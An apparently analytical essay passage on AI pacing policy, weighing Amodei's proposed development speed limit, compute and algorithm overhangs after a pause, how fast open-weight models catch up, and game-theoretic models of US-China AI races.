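Amodei gives no numbers, but we can infer what he must believe from Bostrom's. Bostrom expects research before AGI to lower the risk by 5% to 10% a year. At that rate, two more years would lower a 50% risk only to between 45% and 41%. To halve the risk in two years, research would have to lower it by about 29% a year, slightly more than the 25% Bostrom expects in the second part of his windfall. Amodei's argument therefore works if a good part of the windfall has already arrived. If most of it is still to come, a developer who can delay only once should do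 so after AGI.

Acceleration and pacing also conflict in practice. The quickest way to reach AGI may be to let each new model work on the next one immediately, which Amodei's waiting period would forbid. A government could build more chip factories and still impose the wait, but a company could not comply with it while handing its research over to AI as fast as possible.

### How much delay the lead allows

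Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead. These goals are hard to reconcile because, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

If American developers are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead is gone after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress at their former speed, so they have delayed by nine months. Slowing down less makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay. If the lead is *L* months and developers slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months, and the delay by then is *L*, whatever the value of *s*. A lead of six to twelve months therefore allows at most six to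 twelve months of delay, and less if any of the lead is to remain.

There are two ways around this limit. One is to slow China down as well, which is the purpose of Amodei's export controls and measures against copying. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, a slowdown in the United States would itself slow China somewhat. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if it is judged by whether China could push the frontier forward on its own. The other is the international agreement that Lifland thinks is probably necessary.

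Lifland also estimated how much Amodei's speed limit would delay AI progress, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. In his team's simulations, a wait of 60 to 90 days postponed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five, though the ranges were very wide. On these estimates, the delay would be well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, and it would shorten the American lead by two to five months if China did not slow down too. An agency could lengthen the wait, as Amodei proposes and Lifland recommends, but that would shorten the lead further.

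Anthropic's voluntary measures would do less. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait the company is trying out would postpone those milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it kept to the wait throughout the takeoff. Its six-week delay in training a new model would, by his estimate, postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. He still sees some value in practising such delays.

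Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He was judging the 14 days, and the wait Amodei wants in law is four to six times as long. But the comparison also shows that Häggström doesn't share Amodei's belief that evaluators can foresee danger well enough to tell developers when to slow down.

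### Objections from governments, and the charge of self-interest

President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. That may persuade someone who wants to win the race to accept a delay, but only one shorter than the lead.

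The administration accepted some of the less demanding parts of his plan. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such measures help governments monitor AI development without slowing it. The speed limit would need an act of Congress. The Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

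Chinese commentators objected for the opposite reason. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude the country from global governance. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps export controls designed to hold China back. Alexander expected China to welcome an enforced tie, but Amodei's proposal would keep it behind. Export controls that would lengthen a domestic slowdown could therefore make an international one harder to negotiate.

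Other critics think the companies are serving themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and that nobody outside the company can check how long it postponed its training. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, said that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

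Amodei has some answers. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Independent evaluators with legal rights of access could check the dates that outsiders now have to take on trust. He also wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a procedure reduces Le Pogam's worry about officials but does not remove it, because the agency would still need wide discretion to decide when a model is safe enough.

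The proposals are weak evidence of motive. OpenAI says that it paused the training of its most capable models in September, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it wants shared standards so that companies don't lose ground by being cautious. A company would ask for rules that bind its rivals whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or only wanted to hold them back.

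## Does delay build up unused capacity and add competitors?

While companies hold back their most advanced AI, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. According to premise 2, delay therefore makes AI harder to control, because progress will later resume with a sudden jump and more people will be able to take part. These two claims need separate evidence, and the evidence that more people will be able to take part is much better.

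### What can pile up

An overhang is computing power or know-how that nobody yet uses for frontier AI but that somebody could suddenly put to use.

The most familiar kind consists of chips. If a law froze the size of training runs while factories kept working, companies would use the new chips for something else, such as answering users' questions. When the law lapsed, they could switch those chips to training. Chips can therefore be part of an overhang without sitting idle. In mid-2026 they were probably not idle, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI's output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

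Ideas can also pile up, because researchers may find an algorithm that works in a small test but have no chance to try it at full scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of training models to reason before they answer, which would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2 but became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A third kind of overhang appears only once a system exists, because the machines that trained it can immediately run many copies of it. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text with it. Suppose a developer trains an AGI on 15 trillion tokens in three months. The same machines could then generate up to 45 trillion tokens in the next three months. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for over 100,000 copies running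 continuously. The real number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

These copies would appear even without any delay. A developer who reaches AGI sooner by building a bigger cluster will probably have more copies on the first day.

### A higher level or a faster jump?

Researchers combine progress in chips and algorithms in one measure, "effective compute", which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. A new algorithm that produces an equally capable model with a third of the operations triples effective compute.

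Suppose a treaty freezes the size of training runs for three years while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the treaty ends, a training run of the same size will have 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) as much effective compute as before. If the treaty also slows research, so that algorithms become only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it will have about 3.4 times as much.

Cheaper chips would add to this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar of hardware buys grows about 1.3 times each year, or 2.2 times over three years. After three years, a developer with an unchanged budget would have about 59 times its original effective compute if research continued at full speed, or about 7 times if research slowed.

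These multiples can be converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A model typically scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on easier ones. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that a model's index value rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. A 27-fold gain is therefore worth 6.5 × ln 27, or about 21 points, and a 3.4-fold gain is worth about 8.

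Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 model 21 points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out about two years earlier. It scored GPT-5.5 eight points higher than GPT-5, which came out less than nine months earlier. Slowing research as well as training would make the jump in capability after a delay much smaller.

The freeze doesn't produce a more capable AI than steady progress would have in either case. The index rose by about 32 points in the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, because developers used more computing power as well as better algorithms. A developer who suddenly gained 21 points after a three-year freeze would still be behind where steady progress would have led. The jump would be dangerous because it might happen in a single training run, but people would have had three more years to prepare.

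### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. They used data from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Most newer estimates are higher, and all are very uncertain.

| Source | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
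| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |

The last estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's governance team took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how quickly new models lowered the record for the least training compute used to reach each score. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold. The team settled on 20-fold a year after considering other evidence.

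The method is noisy, with estimates ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the score. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had inflated the estimate because they used unusually large amounts of computing power for what they could do. When MIRI's researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other problems remained. Developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save on training partly by using more computing power to answer each question. Even so, the critic expected the computing power needed for one score to fall about 13-fold in a year, and agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

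But MIRI measured how efficiently a follower can reproduce what somebody else's model already does. Unlike leaders, followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the leading models' text or imitate those models directly. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early imitation that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. Imitation reduces the computing power needed for existing capabilities, but does much less to create new ones. The 20-fold rate can therefore help forecast who will be able to build today's models, but it shouldn't be used to calculate how far the best models would jump after a freeze.

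A freeze might also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of over 20,000, which is a bold extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18. If it is even roughly right, much of the progress that researchers attributed to a steady stream of new ideas came from using a few ideas in ever larger training runs. Those gains would stop while the size of runs was frozen.

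Researchers would also find it harder to know which new ideas were worth keeping. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever algorithms would never have appeared without cheaper computing power, because people find them by trial and error.

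A freeze on large runs would therefore probably leave less than 27 times the effective compute available when it ended, if three is the right rate for normal times. It would also make the first large run afterwards harder to predict. An idea that gave a sixfold gain in a permitted small experiment might give a far greater one at full size, and nobody could be sure without trying it.

### How quickly capabilities spread

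Falling costs bring in competitors whether or not anyone pauses. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion today. Here is what a run with the same result would cost later at different rates of algorithmic progress, if chip prices stayed the same:

| Improvement per year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | $37 million | $4 million |
| 10× | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 20× | $125,000 | about $300 |

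Including the 1.3-fold yearly fall in chip prices would lower the figures in the first row to about $17 million and $1.1 million. None of these sums includes salaries or data. The $300 figure is hardly believable, which is a good reason not to extend a rate measured over about two years for another five. But even at the slowest rate, the cost of the run falls from a very large company's budget to a well-funded startup's.

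Limits on training also weaken as the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow without approval, could do what a prohibited run does today. If it falls tenfold a year, this would take two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore warns that inspectors will have to monitor more and more computing power, or monitor a great deal from the start.

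Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how capabilities spread. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good as the closed one, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

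The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking ability. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. AISI warns that the result covers only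 hacking, and that it had fewer simulated attacks than short tasks to test with.

It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. The open models AISI tested had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before two new closed models made some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had seen. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

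These measurements support part of premise 2 because they show that one developer's achievement does not stay exclusive for long. But they don't show that delay is the cause. Capabilities spread this fast while the leading companies were mostly racing, partly because the leaders kept producing better models for others to learn from. Ho and colleagues also found that only about four months of frontier progress separated the ten most capable models, which came from several companies, so the field that Altman hoped a short timeline would keep small is already crowded.

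### Other technologies that paused

If unused capacity usually caused a sudden jump after a pause, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for them in several hundred graphs of technical progress. To count as an example, a technology had to stop improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving. Progress then had to resume unusually fast because of the better input.

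The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose very fast for two years. It did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once.

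Prohibition in the United States looked like a promising example because factories improved a great deal during the ban, from 1920 to 1933. Nobody has found good data on the cost of making alcohol before and after, but people drank less afterwards, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* conceded that the American navy might have followed a somewhat similar pattern between the world wars, but no other great power's navy did.

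AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 scientists temporarily stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the next year under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban.
- Investors and skilled workers leave a field when the government stops it, and the workers in particular are slow to return.
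- A pause reduces demand for the inputs. Racing cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so a pause in racing does not affect engine makers. AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow the improvement of chips as well.

This search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of those technologies ever stopped for an outside reason while an important input kept improving, so an overhang had few chances to appear. The land speed record did stop this way, and it rose faster afterwards. AI may also differ from other technologies. A reader of AI Impacts pointed out that progress in most technologies depends on research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

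The risk of an overhang depends heavily on the rules of the pause. If companies could still sell access to existing models, they would keep buying chips and retain their engineers, so they could return to training quickly. A total ban would remove much of the demand for both. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible enough to worry about, but that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. That seems right for a long or complete halt, but the worry about an overhang is more convincing for a short freeze on training alone with a known end date.

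### How acceleration can enlarge the overhang

Rapid AI progress can increase the stock of chips, because investors buy chips in the hope of progress and successful models encourage companies to build more data centres. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4. Anyone who wants to keep the overhang small therefore has to compare the chips that would pile up during a slowdown with the extra chips companies would buy if progress accelerated.

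The case for acceleration also assumes that a lack of computing power is what limits progress toward AGI, because using each new chip as it arrives keeps progress gradual only if that is true. AGI may instead require an idea that nobody has had. In that case, the world may already have more than enough chips, and training bigger versions of today's models will not use up the excess capacity. Finding the idea sooner would mean that fewer chips had accumulated by then, but nobody knows how to find it on schedule. More chips might help by allowing more experiments, or they might only make the eventual jump in capability bigger. A plan to use up unused capacity early could therefore fail, and its supporters can't tell in advance whether the limit will be computing power or a missing idea.

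Some unused ideas might also stay unused for years if nobody tried to exploit them. Using up an overhang early makes later progress smoother only if somebody was going to use it soon anyway and the early demonstration doesn't attract new money and researchers. If it does attract them, the developer has prevented one sudden jump in capability but made the next one come sooner.

### What a head start can do

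Costs fall for latecomers whoever builds AGI first. The first developer can hope to have more time before they arrive, and here acceleration does have something to offer. If the cost of building AGI falls by a constant factor each year, then

head start in years = log(first developer's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost).

If the cost of building AGI falls threefold a year, a developer with $1 billion can build it three years before a follower with $37 million. By spending $3 billion instead, the developer could build it a year earlier and extend the head start to four years. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same extra money would add only about six months. The head start grows only if the developer gets ahead by spending more, because discovering better algorithms and publishing them would let followers build AGI sooner too.

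The formula also assumes that followers learn nothing from the first system. They would at least learn that AGI is possible, and they might be able to train their own systems on the first system's answers. To keep the extra year, a developer would have to restrict access to the system and guard its methods, which would conflict with staged release.

Then the developer has to use the time to restrain the followers or protect people from them. Protection is already being tried in computer security. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Once an open model is out, its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards, so this time to prepare ends permanently.

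A developer that reaches a dangerous capability first can find weaknesses and warn the people who maintain software, but the window is useful only if millions of users also install the repairs before others catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates that contained them.

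## Can the race be stopped, and does speeding up help a racer?

A developer that speeds up keeps its head start only if rivals don't speed up in response. According to premise 1, they will keep racing in any case. Some racers say they would rather not. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes this exchange and asks what makes coordination so hard.

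### The prisoner's dilemma and the value of losing safely

The usual model of the race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with scores before arguing that it is the wrong model. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If the rival holds back, racing raises the country's score from 3 to 4. If the rival races, racing raises it from 0 to 2. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

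Critics of a moratorium often argue that a country that stops alone helps its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that the United States would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

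But the dilemma follows from the scores, and the scores change if losing control of AI would harm both sides. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that two equally advanced countries can each race or go slowly. Count a country's own safe win as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and the rival's safe win as *v*. If the rival goes slowly, racing gives the country an 80% chance of winning and a 70% chance of a safe outcome whoever wins. Going slowly gives it 50% and 90%. Then

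racing is worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.56 + 0.14*v*, and

going slowly is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.45 + 0.45*v*.

Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.35, so a country should race if it considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe, but not if it considers that victory half as good as its own.

Now suppose that the rival races. Going slowly leaves the country a 20% chance of winning and a 70% chance of a safe outcome. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but the chance of a safe outcome falls to, say, 60%. Racing is then worth 0.3 + 0.3*v* and going slowly 0.14 + 0.56*v*, so racing is better if *v* is below about 0.62. The same technology can therefore produce three different situations:

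| Value of the rival's safe win | Best choice if the rival goes slowly | Best choice if the rival races | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.35 to 0.62 | Go slowly | Race | Trust problem |
| Above 0.62 | Go slowly | Go slowly | No reason to race |

Premise 1 is strongest if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where only enforcement can stop it. In a trust problem (also called a stag hunt), each country wants to go slowly if the other will. They can still race because neither believes the other, but a reliable assurance may be enough to stop them.

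Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real situation is a trust problem. They lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would also reduce other dangers, such as war. If they changed only the score for a mutual race, each country would still do better by racing, scoring 1 instead of 0 if its rival raced and 4 instead of 3 if its rival held back. Their conclusion therefore depends on a smaller prize for the winner or larger gains from cooperation. They also note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination, in which case a country might do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

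### More teams and closer races

The first formal model of such a race was *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student's draft by Currie (2026), uses that model's rules. Each team starts with some capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its choice alone determines the risk for everyone. "Enmity" is the share of the prize that the losers miss out on.

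A simple version shows how this can undermine safety. Let *s* be the leader's chance of avoiding disaster, *e* the enmity and Δ the leader's head start, and suppose that each point of safety costs a point of speed. A follower can overtake only by accepting a chance of safety just below *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake unless

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a head start of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the race limits the leader to at most a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. Halving the enmity raises that limit to 40%.

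Roussel and colleagues conclude from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's work that a moratorium is harder to sustain with more players, and that teams skimp on safety when they know too much about each other's progress. The formula may explain why. If teams' starting capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, and the average chance of avoiding disaster falls from 33% to 17%. Under the same rules, two teams that know neither their own position nor the other's both choose a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. They give up almost all their safety if they know they are almost tied.

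The effect of the number of teams supports Altman's preference for acting while few developers can build AGI, as long as his haste doesn't draw in new teams or close the gaps between existing ones.

### When rivals can see each other stop

However, racers also need to know when a rival has stopped, so secrecy does not solve the problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing the technology can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the more advanced firm's technology level determines the risk. Once both stop, the risk disappears and they keep the profits from their technology.

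If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. It ends no later than the point where

percentage gain in profit from slightly better technology = risk of disaster from developing it,

with the gain calculated as if the rival stood still. A firm left racing alone at that point has nothing more to gain. The other firm can therefore stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and follow.

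The limit at which firms stop by mutual consent may still lie far beyond what is safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially with the level of technology. If being ahead does not affect how the firms divide the market, they stop at a level of about 1.0. If it has a moderate effect, they may continue to about 3.5. The cumulative chance of disaster is 22% in the first case and 78% in the second, though these numbers are only illustrative.

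The result gets worse if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and the danger continues. If detection takes long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing forever becomes a stable outcome in which disaster is certain. With fast enough detection, the race always ends, though each firm would prefer to stop second.

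Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might be irrational and never stop. They simplify the model so that each firm would want to stop at once if the other did. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only if detection is faster still.

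This supports Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, who could report a stop quickly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's reasoning implies, though, that the evaluators should not tell companies exactly how close their rivals are. The model also assumes that firms can't restart after they stop. A real company could resume training overnight, and negotiators probably fear that form of cheating most.

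### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries. Each country can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes the risk but makes it slower. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs *C*, which can be greater than 1. For two equally capable countries, pausing is the better response to a rival that also pauses if

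*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × ½ − 1.

Here σ measures how much chance affects who wins. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches about 1.6. If *C* is at least about 8.9, each country should pause even if the other races. On the scale of the earlier illustration, these thresholds correspond to *v* of about 0.61 and 0.90. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for *C* fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because there is less to win.

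The model produces the same three situations as the table, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. It also produces a fourth, Subversion, when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. With the first values of *W* and σ, the leader should pause on its own once *C* exceeds about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind should race against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. So a large lead makes the leader more willing to pause but its rival less willing, and a mutual pause needs a greater shared fear of catastrophe than it would between equals.

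It is unclear whether governments fear catastrophe enough to stop the race. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they argue that the perceived danger is growing. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe and controllable. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This evidence concerns voters and officials, but a few leaders may decide whether to race. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration, which wants "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

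The model also favors a moratorium by assuming that one of the countries still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and does so without risk. If a pause only reduced the risk, it would be worth less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so the model does not test their claim that such doubt encourages restraint. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper does establish the narrower point that racing is not automatically in a country's interest, even if the country cares only about itself.

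### Most technologies are not races

In all these models, the case for racing weakens as the winner's advantage shrinks. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that being first usually makes little difference. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants did not become world rulers, and every developed country now has electric power. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or did not. Most military technology is more like the stealth bomber, which left its inventor's enemies with only slightly worse planes.

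Alexander thinks AI would be like the bomb only in a very fast takeoff, in which a rival six months ahead might gain centuries of technology overnight. But he expects that developers would then lose control of AI, because they would have no time to correct one system before the next appeared. So he accuses some who favor racing of inconsistency. They dismiss the danger of misalignment by saying that AI is just another technology, then reject any delay by saying that losing the race would be a disaster.

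He sees little reason to fear a rival's victory even if superintelligence stays under human control. There would be so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could afford to let people live as they liked, and he thinks China's leader Xi Jinping would meet that low standard. In the earlier illustration, this would make *v* close to 1. Many people would disagree, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America to race and fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also give power to a dictator at home.

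Alexander's choice between an ordinary technology and an overnight singularity leaves out the cases in between. A country with a one-year lead in AI might not be able to rule the world, but it might be able to break into an enemy's military networks. He concedes that AI might decide the outcome of a badly timed war. He also wrote before GPT-5, when AI did far less of the work of building its successors, so a growing lead is easier to imagine now.

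Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more cautious version of the argument. The most advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose systems are only a step behind. The leader would therefore need to pull far ahead, and the follower would try to stop it. On a common five-level scale, experts generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably keep out a powerful state's best hackers. A country facing defeat could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. An intelligence explosion might open a gap before the follower could do either, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the result.

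### Are the United States and China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its main motive in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. American officials often talk as if the United States is racing. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and lets Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd if it were racing for world domination.

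There is less sign of such a race on the Chinese side. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no sign of one in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence about its investments. He concludes that people linked to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. But public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, and at least one big Chinese company, Alibaba, has superintelligence as a goal in its roadmap.

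Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many leading models. The open models are the best evidence that governments were not seeking domination, since a government that was would be unlikely to let its companies publish their work. Low government spending is much weaker evidence, because private companies pay for most of the development.

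China therefore does not appear to be in a national race to superintelligence, but Chinese and American companies are in a commercial one. Commercial competition is enough to keep AI advancing, which is all that the first half of premise 1 requires. But a commercial race is much easier to stop than a national one, because a government can restrain its own companies by law and has less reason to fear doing so if no foreign government is trying to use AI to dominate it. A declared national race would remove that option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless and bring about the race it feared.

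### If the rival races regardless

The strongest reply to this is that a country can't count on its rival to hold back. If the rival will race regardless, the rival creates most of the danger by itself, and a country that holds back mainly gives up its chance of winning.

A government can conclude that it should race without being certain that its rival will. In the illustration, setting *v* = 0.5 makes the situation a trust problem. A country then loses 0.045 by racing if its rival would go slowly, and gains 0.03 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the better bet if the chance that the rival will race regardless is above 60%. This assumes a second racer lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 70% to 60%. If the second racer adds no danger, the threshold falls to 30%.

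Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that a country can influence its rival. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, while holding back keeps an agreement with inspections and penalties possible.

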